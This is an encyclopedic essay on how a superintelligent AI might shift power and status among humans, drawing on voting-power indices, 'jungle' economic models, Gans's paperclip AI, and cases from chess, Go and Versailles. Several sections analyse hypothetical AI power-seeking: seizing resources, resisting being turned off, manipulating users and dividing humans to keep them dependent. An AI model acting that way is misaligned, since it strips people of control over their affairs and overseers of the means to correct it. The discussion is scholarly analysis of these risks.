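# Relative power of humans and a superintelligent AI over human affairs

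## The question, and what power and status mean in it

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Building one would change how much power people have relative to it, and perhaps relative to each other. One view is that human rivalries would become trivial, because a president and a shop assistant would be about equally unable to affect what the system did, much as it makes little difference to humans which gorilla leads a troop. Another is that some person, company or government would direct the system and so have far more power than everyone else, which would make the contest for that position all-important.

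Both answers assume that the system could do far more than any person, but they differ on whether a human would direct it. Both also rely on words that people use loosely, especially "power". A billionaire, a film star and a prime minister all rank high among humans, but in different ways, and an AI would not necessarily lower their standing equally.

### Superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

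The definition of superintelligence follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's from 2014, which sets a high bar. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) uses a lower one. The systems it considers need only outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. They must also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to work out what gaining or keeping power would bring them. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but would not qualify, because it has no model of anything beyond the board. The lower bar matters here because power could shift a good deal before any system was superintelligent.

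As of December 2026, no publicly known AI is superintelligent. The strongest models are better than the best humans at some kinds of cognitive work and worse at others. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the leading AI companies they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research, though they still do poorly at much open-ended research. Carlsmith judged in 2021 that existing systems lacked planning, awareness of their strategic situation, or both, but that is no longer a fair description. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

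Alignment means making an AI's aims match those of its makers, its operators, or humanity at large, and it matters a great deal which. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when the system's designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. A trading program that loses money through a bad forecast is incompetent, while one that moves the money somewhere its designers never wanted it to go is misaligned. He compares this to the difference between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the firm.

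Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome for third parties. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Bob, who cares only about maximising the number of paperclips, builds Fred, who cares only about the same thing. Fred is fully aligned with Bob, but this is bad for everyone who needs metal for something else. So if a company aligned a superintelligence with its own aims, that would settle very little about how the rest of humanity would fare.

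Loss of control is a state in which no human or human institution can correct, redirect or stop an AI system. Loss of control and misalignment can each occur without the other. A system that shared humanity's aims might still be impossible for anyone to correct, redirect or stop. Carlsmith imagines a misaligned AI that remains correctable: it runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but the system does not try to keep control of the grid, and engineers can take that control away.

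People can also hand work over to machines without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies the danger as the permanent loss of the means of revision, which is people's practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions, and change the arrangements that govern AI. Humans could lose all of that and remain numerous and materially prosperous. A parliament that lets an AI draft the national budget keeps control as long as it could go back to drafting the budget itself, but it might not be able to after twenty years without human budget officials.

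### Power, and some things that resemble it

Power over human affairs is the ability to change what happens to people, whether or not others want it. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) examines a similar definition by the political theorist Brian Barry, for whom power is the "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been", towards what the person wants. Barry separates power from luck, which is the chance of getting what you want without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, events will go Mexico's way more often, but this alone makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful.

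People might live very well under a superintelligence that happened to want what they wanted. But whether they had any power would depend on what would happen if they came to want something else.

Lukes and Haglund distrust the distinction between luck and power. Their main target is the political scientist Keith Dowding, who holds that some groups are "systematically lucky". Capitalists, for instance, get much of what they want from governments without having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on how capitalists behave. They argue that when outcomes match a group's interests year after year, something is sustaining the match, usually power. The reply is convincing when the favoured group has leverage over the decision-makers. Humans might have such leverage over a superintelligence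 that needed their labour or feared their resistance. If it needed nothing from them and feared nothing, their good fortune would be luck in Barry's sense, however long it lasted.

Power can also shape what people want. Lukes and Haglund cite the campaign to repeal the American estate tax, which Republicans often presented as help for small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets the tax reached. Nobody had to overrule a farmer whom the campaign had persuaded. Something similar could happen in conversation with an AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for it in transcripts of real chats with AI assistants, and counts users as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they come away with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgements or actions that are not authentically theirs. Situational disempowerment describes what happened to one user in one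 exchange, which is much narrower than humanity losing its say, and it leaves open whether the user's underlying capacities have suffered.

Resources are a means to power and a poor measure of it. Carlsmith defines power in terms close to resources, as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, with money as an obvious case. The philosopher Peter Morriss called reducing power to the resources that give rise to it the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding answers that whether this is a fallacy depends on how one measures the resources. An example in Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) shows why this measurement is easy to get wrong. Three people hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes in a council that decides by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can do it alone, so all three have the same power, even though the largest holding is more than three times the smallest.

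It also matters whether one measures a person's power on its own or relative to that of others. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure of the first kind. They count the goals a person could attain, given how other people and the AI behave, and take the logarithm to base 2, so someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. If an AI's inventions doubled the number of goals each person could attain, everyone would gain exactly one bit. People's power relative to one another would stay the same, while the AI's lead over all of them might grow much larger. The two rival answers disagree about relative power, meaning how much difference one party can make compared with the others in the same situation.

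An office may not give its holder the power it appears to carry. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A principal, the party that assigns a task, may keep every right on paper while the agent that carries it out makes the decisions, because the principal is overloaded or the matter is urgent. An agent with more real authority shows more initiative, but the principal loses control. A minister who signs whatever an AI recommends, with no independent means of judging it, has formal authority but little real authority.

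Status is a person's rank in the eyes of a group whose opinion that person cares about. A ceremonial monarch has high status but very little power, while an official few people could name may set interest rates for millions. Status and power often go together, and most of the elite, meaning the people who now hold unusual political, economic or technical power, also have high status. But status exists in other people's opinions, and an AI could take over every important decision without changing those opinions much. Evidence that humans had lost their power would therefore not by itself show that they had stopped ranking one another.

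### What humans could lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what would follow for people if AI systems acquired great power. He distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do things they would not otherwise do, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself. A good basketball coach has power over the team, but the players consent to it and benefit from it, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power-over, "incapacitation" for people's loss of the power to build decent lives, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation.

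People could suffer one of these losses without the others. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans in that future can live well, but they have no say in most of what happens. The reverse would be true if a dictator ruled the world through an obedient AI. Almost everyone would be dominated, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because one human's whims would still determine what happens. An account of what humanity as a whole loses can therefore miss how the remaining power is divided among humans, which matters most to the question of rank.

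Bales also rejects the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain must be another's loss. Gaining domination does require someone else's loss, since nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but gaining power-to does not. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do more, and the patients can do more too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, that it helps with almost any goal, is a reason for them to seek power-to.

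The conclusion that humans lose out therefore needs a further assumption. An AI might seek control over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires capabilities in a middle range, a "Goldilocks zone", where the system is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to still need or fear them. The argument is also simplest if force serves the system better than trade, though Bales allows that an AI could gain some power over people peacefully, through economic levers and social manipulation. Alternatively, an AI might take resources that people need without having any interest in controlling them. Whether it would do so depends on the scope of its goals, since a system with a modest task needs few resources, while one whose goals extend over long periods and vast scales might never have enough. Bales considers the existing arguments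 for the most extreme assumptions speculative and leaves open how likely radical disempowerment is.

His objection to the short argument is weaker when applied to relative power. If an AI's ability to shape events grows while a person's stays the same, that person's relative power falls, even though nobody took anything away.

### A vote between one AI and three humans

A small voting model illustrates these distinctions. The Penrose-Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, measures how often a voter's support is decisive. In Napel's description, one lists every combination of the other voters who might be in favour and checks whether adding this voter turns defeat into victory. With n voters there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, and the voter's power is the share of them in which the voter makes that difference. To compare voters, one can divide each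 score by the total so that the scores add up to 1.

Suppose an AI has 51 votes and three humans have 25, 15 and 9. If a proposal needs 51 votes to pass, the AI's vote determines the outcome in all eight combinations of the humans' votes, and no human's vote can change it.

If the number of votes needed rises to 60, the AI can no longer act alone, but it needs only one human to agree with it, even the one with 9 votes. The AI is decisive in seven of the eight combinations of human votes, failing only where no human agrees with it. Each human is decisive in exactly one, where the AI is in favour and the other two humans are against. Scaled to add up to 1, that gives the AI 7/10 and each human 1/10. The humans therefore have equal power despite their different numbers of votes. If they voted without the AI, 25 of their 49 votes would be a majority, and the largest holder would decide every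 vote.

The humans have equal power in this example because of the voting rule as well as the AI's dominance. If 70 votes are needed to decide, the AI needs either the human with 25 votes or both of the others, and the largest human has three times the power of each of the other two. The AI's power also depends on how many votes it has. If it has 40 votes and the humans have 30, 18 and 12, with 51 needed to decide, its share drops to 1/2 because the humans together can outvote it, and each human has 1/6.

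| AI's votes | Humans' votes | Votes needed | AI's share of power | Humans' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25, 15, 9 | 51 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 51 | 25, 15, 9 | 60 | 7/10 | 1/10, 1/10, 1/10 |
| 51 | 25, 15, 9 | 70 | 1/2 | 3/10, 1/10, 1/10 |
| 40 | 30, 18, 12 | 51 | 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested that assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. It is doubtful here too, since three humans facing an AI may well share interests. If they always voted together, their 60 votes would always beat the AI's 40, and the AI would have no power. If the AI had 51 votes and a decision needed 60, the AI and the humans' bloc of 49 could each block any decision.

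Holding such a bloc together would be hard, because the AI needs only one defector and can make an offer to each human in turn. The index doesn't account for such offers, or for persuasion more generally. Napel notes that in practice voters' interests, friendships and rhetorical skill can outweigh the voting rule, and a superintelligence would presumably be very persuasive. The index also takes the voting rule as given. The humans' power came entirely from raising the threshold from 51 to 60, so whoever can lower it again has power that these fractions don't measure.

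The fractions also don't depend on what the AI wants. Suppose 51 votes are enough to decide a question, and the AI always votes as the human with 9 votes tells it to. That human, formally the weakest of the three, now decides every question. If the AI instead always votes with the majority of the three humans, it still casts the winning vote every time, but its authority is purely formal.

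## The argument from relative status

Hobbes gave an early version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), with a sovereign in place of the AI. He wrote that subjects are equal in the presence of their sovereign, just as servants are equal in the presence of their master. Some subjects shine more than others when they are out of his sight, but before him "they shine no more than the stars in presence of the sun".

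Hobbes thought that rank would survive under a sovereign. In the same passage he calls sovereignty "the fountain of honour", because the sovereign creates every lord, earl and duke and decides what signs of respect people owe one another. The sovereign needs this power, in Hobbes's view, because people rate themselves highly and others low, and their quarrels over it would otherwise lead to war. A duke has no standing beside the king but ranks far above a farmhand for as long as the king wishes. If a superintelligence took the king's place, human ranks might likewise survive if it granted or upheld them.

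The comparison is imperfect, because Hobbes's sovereign is strong only through other people. His armies and revenues come from his subjects, whether they agreed to obey him or submitted after a conquest. Hobbes says that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, since the rulers' strength consists in their subjects' vigour. A king therefore has practical reasons to reward able people and keep order among the rest. An AI that needed no human labour would lack those reasons, though its training might have given it others.

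### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence would decide the outcomes that matter.
2. Its lead over any human would dwarf the gaps between humans.
3. So the gaps between humans would make no difference.
4. So it is pointless for humans to compete over them.

The essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* defends a recent version, aimed at people who hope that shares in AI companies will secure their future. It assumes that AI can do all work better and more cheaply than humans, and argues that workers will lose their place first. The owners of the AI companies will be next. A state at war can seize their assets without harming production, because the AIs will keep working for whoever is in charge. Officials will go last, since a government that waits for humans to deliberate will lose to one that doesn't. The essay ends by asking why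 "planet-spanning minds" would favour some primates over others because of a piece of paper.

Premise 1 assumes that great intelligence brings great power, which is disputable, and that no human directs the AI. If one did, like the human who told the AI how to vote in the earlier example, that human would decide the outcomes. So the premise requires the AI to act on aims that no particular human sets, whether or not they are its own. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* supports this partly by doubting that a superhuman mind would be happy to work as a butler to primates. That is a guess about how a brilliant human would feel in the AI's position, but an AI's aims depend on its training. The point about slow governments is better, because it would apply even to an AI with no ambitions.

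But in the essay's own story, once the state has expropriated the owners, the only people who still count are those "within one degree of the nuclear launch codes". So even if the argument is right about the eventual outcome, rank among humans could matter more than ever during the transition.

Premise 2 depends on what one measures. Humans differ much less in intelligence than in wealth or power over others. Someone with $100 billion has ten million times as much money as someone with $10,000. An AI with ten times the billionaire's resources would be proportionally far closer to the billionaire than the billionaire is to the other person. A superintelligence would by definition be far better than everyone at cognitive work, but its lead in resources would have to be enormous to far exceed the existing differences between humans.

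The weakest step is from 2 to 3. A gap can look tiny beside something else and still have all its effects. Hobbes makes this point in an earlier chapter on perception, where he says that the stars act on our eyes as much by day as by night, and that we fail to notice only because the sun acts more strongly. Similarly, if an AI is a million times stronger than either of two men, the stronger man can still take the weaker one's coat. A gap that is "dwarfed" therefore "makes no difference" only if the AI also stops it from affecting what each person gets, either by taking everything or by guaranteeing each person a share.

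Conclusion 4 requires further assumptions. Rank could still affect who builds a superintelligence and with what aims, even if it makes no difference afterwards. People may also want rank for its own sake. Competing for rank would be pointless only for those who want it as a means to lasting influence or resources.

### What rank would be irrelevant to

Someone who says that human rank would be irrelevant could mean that it would not affect what happens, or how well people live, or what people care about.

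If no human directs the AI, Premise 1 supports the claim about what happens, but only for the outcomes the AI decides. An AI might decide how humanity uses the Sun's energy but let people choose their own mayors, and then it would still matter to a town who its mayor was.

Even if no human could influence the AI, some people might still live better than others, because the AI might treat people according to their rank, for example by upholding existing property rights. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that wealth would then stay distributed roughly as it was before. If AIs do all the work, nobody can rise by working or founding a company, and if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same return. If one person starts with $10 million and another with $100,000, and their savings grow a thousandfold, they end up with $10 billion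 and $100 million. The first person is still a hundred times richer, even though neither has any say in how the world is run. How much better the richer person lives depends on what the extra money can buy.

Premises 1 and 2 don't directly address what people would care about. At most, premise 2 suggests that people ought to care less about human rank than they do. *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, by the philosopher Guy Kahane, helps to show how far premise 2 supports this. Kahane distinguishes a thing's importance from its intrinsic value and its causal impact. On his account, a thing's importance is how much difference it makes to the overall value in some domain, compared with other things in that domain, and this determines how much attention it deserves. The playwright Ben Jonson would therefore have been more important if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson had written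 the same plays and influenced the same people.

A superintelligence could make presidents less important in world affairs, just as Shakespeare made Jonson less important among playwrights. The presidents' decisions might still have the same effects as before, and their lives, like everyone else's, would be worth just as much. Kahane (2013) points out in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* that a pain is equally bad in a tiny universe and in an infinite one.

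Importance also varies with the domain. In Kahane's example, a tragedy that fills pages of the *Didcot Gazette* may get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England. Being head of a village school could likewise remain important in the village if the AI made little difference there. Kahane also remarks that very trivial things often attract obsessive attention, so even if rank had become trivial, that would be poor evidence that people would lose interest in it.

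### The jungle model

Whether rank would affect how well people live depends largely on what the AI leaves for them. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) makes this more exact with an economic model of a society in which people get things by force instead of trade. The stock of goods is fixed, and everyone is ranked by strength. Each person has preferences over the goods and a limit on how much they can consume. A stronger person can take anything that a weaker one holds. Strength can be physical, but it can also be seniority, which gets people the best spaces in an office car park, or the ability to persuade others to act against their own interests.

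The society is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything that is either unclaimed or held by someone weaker. One such equilibrium results when the strongest person takes whatever they like best, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an equilibrium always exists. Under standard assumptions, it is also unique and efficient. Efficiency means only that nobody could gain without someone else losing, so the weakest person can still end up with nothing.

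Suppose there are 100 units of a single good and three humans who each want 20. An AI stronger than all of them takes what it wants first.

| AI wants | Left for humans | Strongest human | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI wants nothing, all three humans get what they want and 40 units go unused, so it makes no difference which of them is strongest. If the AI wants 60, the two stronger humans get all they want and the third gets nothing. If it wants 100, no human gets anything, and rank again makes no difference. Rank matters only when the AI wants more than 40 units but less than 100, because it then leaves the humans something, but less than the 60 they want between them.

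In that middle range, the conclusion of the argument from relative status is backwards. Without the AI, the weakest human would have had 20 units like everyone else. An AI that wants 60 units makes human rank matter where it didn't before.

The weakest human still loses if the AI robs someone else. Suppose three humans hold 20 units each, and the AI takes the 40 unclaimed units and then the strongest human's 20. The strongest human replaces the loss by taking 20 from one of the other two. If the victim is the second strongest, that person takes 20 from the weakest, who has nobody to take from.

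Economic growth would not necessarily change this. If the AI's inventions raised the stock from 100 units to 1,000 and the AI took 960, the humans would have 40 to share, the same as when it took 60 out of 100.

The example relies on humans being satisfied with 20 units. If they always wanted more, the strongest human would take everything the AI left, and rank would matter unless the AI took all 100. Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limits on consumption in their model on the grounds that a person can physically use only so much. They accept that people's desire for wealth may have no limit, but attribute this to wanting influence, display or status, which they leave out of the model.

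### Gans's paperclip-making AI

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) adds to this model an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, as in Bostrom's thought experiment. Gans uses an extension of the model from *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard 2017) that lets a strong agent take from many weaker ones at once. His first result, which covers the last row of the table, is that an AI stronger than every human takes everything if it could use it all. If it wants less than the total, it leaves the rest.

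An AI that needs few resources at first might later need more. A paperclip factory uses metal and few other materials, but the AI could invest in ways to make paperclips out of those too. A fixed production target might not prevent this. Gans repeats Bostrom's point that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be certain it had counted correctly, and might go on using resources to check. If so, the situations in the middle rows of the table could be temporary and lead to the one in the last row.

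Gans then drops the assumption that the AI is strong from the start. The AI now begins with no power, and to gain more it must use resources taken from the humans it has already overtaken. It therefore works its way up the human ranking from the bottom. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, the AI ends up with everything, and the strongest humans only lose their share later than the others. If at some point the next increase would use more than it brings in, the AI stops there, and only the humans ranked above that point keep their resources.

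His main, more hopeful conclusion is that a paperclip-making AI might choose not to seek power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must build one whose goal is gaining power. This power-seeking AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want its resources, so the paperclip AI would face the same danger that humans face when they build AI. It would foresee this and not switch the power-seeking AI on. It would then remain unable to seize anything and would have to trade for what it needed, so humans would be no worse off. In that case, Premise 1 would be false and human ranks would stay much the same.

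This result depends heavily on the assumption that self-improvement means creating a separate agent with different aims. Gans acknowledges that the danger would return if an AI could become more powerful while keeping its original goal, and he leaves open whether it could. The result also applies only to agents that foresee the danger. A person could switch on a power-seeking AI carelessly, or out of fear that a rival would do it first.

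### Limits of the model

A strong agent in the jungle loses nothing by using force. In *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024), it only has to appear at a weaker agent's door for the weaker one to move out. If force used up resources, high rank could protect people even from an AI that wanted everything. An AI that had to use up 25 units to take 20 from the strongest human, but only 1 to take 20 from the weakest, would rob only the weakest.

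The strong might also do better by bargaining. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, Houba and Luttens (2025) study two agents who can also trade, where the stronger can seize some things but not others. The stronger agent threatens to seize what it can, then negotiates. They conclude that the division force alone would produce is "rarely the correct snapshot" of the position when trade begins. If an AI needed something it could get only by agreement, a person who could provide it would have bargaining power, however weak that person was otherwise.

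A single ranking by strength leaves out differences between kinds of power. Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* distinguishes dominance from bargaining power, and both from the ability to get what one wants. In 1774 Louis XV of France died of smallpox despite his authority and wealth. That year an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, deliberately infected his family with cowpox to protect them from smallpox. A superintelligence that gave everyone expert knowledge might remove an advantage like Jesty's over his neighbours but leave a king's authority and wealth intact.

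The basic model also doesn't allow the weak to form coalitions. Hobbes dismissed the idea that a king could be more powerful than each of his subjects but less powerful than all of them together. He argued that the sovereign already wields their combined strength. That argument would not rule out humans being collectively stronger than an AI whose strength came from elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues analyse coalitions whose members can turn on one another, and find conditions under which the most powerful individuals are left out of the ruling group.

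A numerical example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose an AI has 10 units of power and three humans have 5, 4 and 3, and that in any group, members with more than half its power can expel the rest. The humans have 12 of the 22 units, so together they can expel the AI. They also have reason to stay together. If two of them expelled the third, the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker, so the weaker should refuse to take part. Siding with the AI would be no safer, since it would have more than half the power in any group with only one or two humans and could expel them later. The humans therefore exclude the AI because it is too strong to be a safe ally. If the AI's power exceeded 12, however, it could expel all three humans even if they stayed together.

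The model also assumes that people care only about what they themselves hold, which makes it a poor guide to status. Richter and Rubinstein give an example with three houses in a circle, where a stronger person can force a weaker one to swap. The strongest and second strongest people each want to live immediately clockwise of the other. Only one can have that wish at a time, and the other can get it by swapping houses with the weakest person. The first then loses their wish and does the same, so the swaps never end.

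Finally, the AI in the jungle takes what it wants and ignores what people do to each other afterwards. One reader replying to Wentworth's essay expects a single dominant AI, and thinks human hierarchy would end if that AI left people some resources and fully protected them from one another. If it had favourites, or let people exploit each other in ways that didn't threaten it, the hierarchy would continue at a lower level. With 40 units left in the example, an AI that enforced equal shares would give each human 13⅓, and being stronger wouldn't get anyone more. If it instead gave 20 units each to two humans it favoured and nothing to the third, the amounts would be the same as in the jungle, but the humans would have reason to compete for the AI's favour rather than for strength, much as Hobbes's subjects depended on the sovereign for their titles.

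## Would people still compete for rank and wealth?

People compete partly for things that a superintelligence might be able to give everyone, such as medicine and comfort. They also compete to be ahead of other people, and no invention can put everyone in the top tenth. If enough human competition is about being ahead, it could continue no matter how powerful an AI became.

### Positional goods and reference groups

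In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things people value because they have more of them than others do. Not everyone can have such goods, since a secluded house stops being secluded once everyone builds nearby, and a senior job requires other people to be junior. Hirsch compared competing for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and no one sees better. He expected economic growth to make this competition fiercer, because people who already have enough food and clothing spend more of their extra income on things that growth can't multiply.

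Suppose a bay has room for 100 houses and 1,000 families want one. The houses go to the 100 families willing and able to pay the most. If AI makes every family a hundred times richer, the same 100 families can still outbid the rest, and the price goes up about a hundredfold. The other 900 can buy far more of everything else but still can't get a house on the bay.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people care most about their rank among those they deal with regularly, and that they give up income for it. He observed that in many firms the most productive workers earn less than the value of what they produce, while the least productive earn more. He explained that the best workers accept lower pay in exchange for being at the top, and the others need extra pay to put up with being below them. But employers might also level out pay because they can't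 measure each person's output well, so the pattern is only suggestive evidence for his view.

A person's reference group is the people they compare themselves with. During the Second World War, Samuel Stouffer and colleagues surveyed American soldiers for *The American Soldier* (1949). They found that men in the Military Police were happier with their chances of promotion than men in the Air Corps, where promotion was much faster. The usual explanation is that a military policeman who hadn't been promoted knew few men who had, while an unpromoted airman knew many.

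For *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earns $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the second, the respondent earns $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to be richer than other people.

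The answers depended on the good. Far more people chose four weeks of vacation while others got eight than two weeks while others got one. People cared most about their relative position when the good was attractiveness or praise from a supervisor. These were hypothetical choices by people at one university, and some respondents may have ignored the instruction about prices and thought of the houses a high relative income would buy. Still, the survey suggests that many people care about relative income for reasons that general abundance wouldn't remove, and that many others don't.

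### Would a superintelligence be in anyone's reference group?

The "others" in the survey were human. If respondents had counted a superintelligence with trillions of dollars among them, they would have been far behind it in both worlds and might as well have taken the $100,000. The argument from relative status therefore predicts people's feelings correctly only if they compare themselves with the AI.

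The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) that people compare their abilities with those of others close to them in ability, and do so less as the gap grows. In his example, a beginner at chess does not compare himself with the masters. On this theory, the further ahead an AI was, the less it would affect how people ranked themselves.

The blog No Set Gauge similarly predicts that in a world where AIs are better at everything, the only realistic ambitions left would be "local social and political games" within a person's own network and class (quoted in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*). People would have little reason to care about a stranger's poems or philosophy when an AI's were better, but they would still care about what their friends did. This would be a great loss for anyone who hoped to be famous, but people could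 still compete for status among their friends, for example by trying to be the funniest.

### Chess, Go and mathematics

Machines already outperform people in a few fields where people care intensely about rank. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the gap has since grown much wider. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, while the best chess programs are rated around 3,600 on their own lists. The two scales don't match exactly, but if they did, a player rated 750 points below an opponent would expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(750/400)), or about 1.3%, of the available points.

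People still play chess, and there is no sign that the machines' lead has put them off. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in 2025 that it had passed 200 million registered members, though many of those accounts are inactive. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, and the Esports World Cup added a chess event in 2025 with $1.5 million in prizes. The top prizes have not clearly grown, since Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. The boom in chess owes a lot to the pandemic, to streaming and to *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama that Netflix said 62 million households watched in its first four weeks. Programs also play championships against each other at a far higher standard, but with much smaller audiences.

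Chess still has a human ranking because it excludes machines. Chess.com closes the accounts of people who use a program to choose their moves. Some people cheat this way even though they could play against the program, a stronger opponent, for free at any time, which shows how much they want to be ahead of other humans.

The best-known case of someone who did compare himself with a machine is Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had been among the world's best Go players for over a decade. He lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He was also in a dispute with the Korean professionals' association over fees, and younger players had overtaken him, so the machine may not have been his only reason for retiring.

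Most other Go professionals kept competing. Shin Jin-seo, who became the top-ranked player, won the 2023 Ing Cup and its first prize of $400,000. Many players now use Go programs as coaches. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 and found that their decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared.

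Lee's reaction fits Festinger's theory better than it first seems to, because he had few human superiors and AlphaGo was the opponent closest to him in ability. A player ranked 300th in the world had always had superiors and could treat AlphaGo as one more. Similarly, a superintelligence might do the most damage to the self-esteem of people whose standing depends on being the best at something, and very little to everyone else's.

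Mathematics is a harder case than chess, because people want theorems for reasons unrelated to who proved them. A chess tournament can ban computers and still give its audience what they came for, but a mathematician who refuses to use machine proofs has fewer theorems to work with.

Mathematicians could still compete for rank if it came to depend on something besides proving theorems. The Fields Medalist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians contribute human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. If he was right, they could compete to explain results that a machine had proved, at least until machines explained them better too.

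Credit for the proofs themselves would be harder to divide. It affects who gets jobs and prizes, so people have reason to fight over it even when they agree about what the machine did. But if a machine did most of the work on every paper, credit would be weak evidence of who was the better mathematician, and the profession might need another way to rank its members.

### Versailles

People in these fields still compete with each other although a machine is stronger, but chess programs have no power over chess players. The court of Louis XIV at Versailles is closer to the argument from relative status, because the king had far more power than anyone else there. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in *The Court Society* (1969) that the French nobility had lost its independent military and economic strength to the crown, and that nobles then competed harder for marks of the king's favour.

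Elias describes the king's morning routine, at which six groups of people entered the bedroom in a fixed order. One official held the right sleeve of the royal nightshirt as it came off, and another held the left. He also retells a story about Marie Antoinette, queen a century later, who stood undressed in the cold while her shift passed from one lady to another, because women of higher rank kept arriving and each had the right to hand it to her. The ceremonies bored many of the people who took part, but anyone who gave up a privilege lost standing to those who kept theirs, so they kept taking part. When Marie Antoinette relaxed the rules, high-ranking nobles protested.

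If Elias is right, people can lose most of their power and still care intensely about rank, much as captive chimpanzees compete for status while their keepers control the food. The king encouraged rivalry among the nobles because it kept them divided and dependent on him. An AI that wanted to prevent humans from uniting might do the same, though one with nothing to fear from them wouldn't need to.

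Historians have since challenged the claim that the nobles had lost so much. Jeroen Duindam, in *Myths of Power* (1995), argues that Elias exaggerated the king's control and underrated what courtiers could gain, since daily access to the king brought influence over appointments, pensions and policy. William Beik's study of Languedoc, *Absolutism and Society in Seventeenth-Century France* (1985), describes a king who ruled by cooperating with the provincial elite and sharing tax revenue with them. On this account, a noble who competed to hold the king's shirt was pursuing real money and power.

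That weakens Versailles as evidence that people will compete for empty honours. It suggests instead that people will compete for a ruler's favour if the ruler has valuable things to give and gives some people more than others. Louis had to keep rewarding nobles because he needed them to command his armies and govern his provinces, whereas a superintelligence might not need people for such work.

### Who would own the galaxies?

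In 2026, a dispute developed over whether wealth would still matter after superintelligence. It began with *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in which the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the heirs of today's investors could end up owning galaxies. *Dos Capital*, a reply, lists the conditions for this. AI and robots would have to replace all labour, so that income went only to owners of capital. Returns would have to be high, with better opportunities for wealthier investors, and governments would have to redistribute little. The reply also lists assumptions that it says Trammell and Patel left unstated, such as that humans keep control of their investments and that property claims hold however large they become. It agrees that inequality would grow without limit if all these assumptions held.

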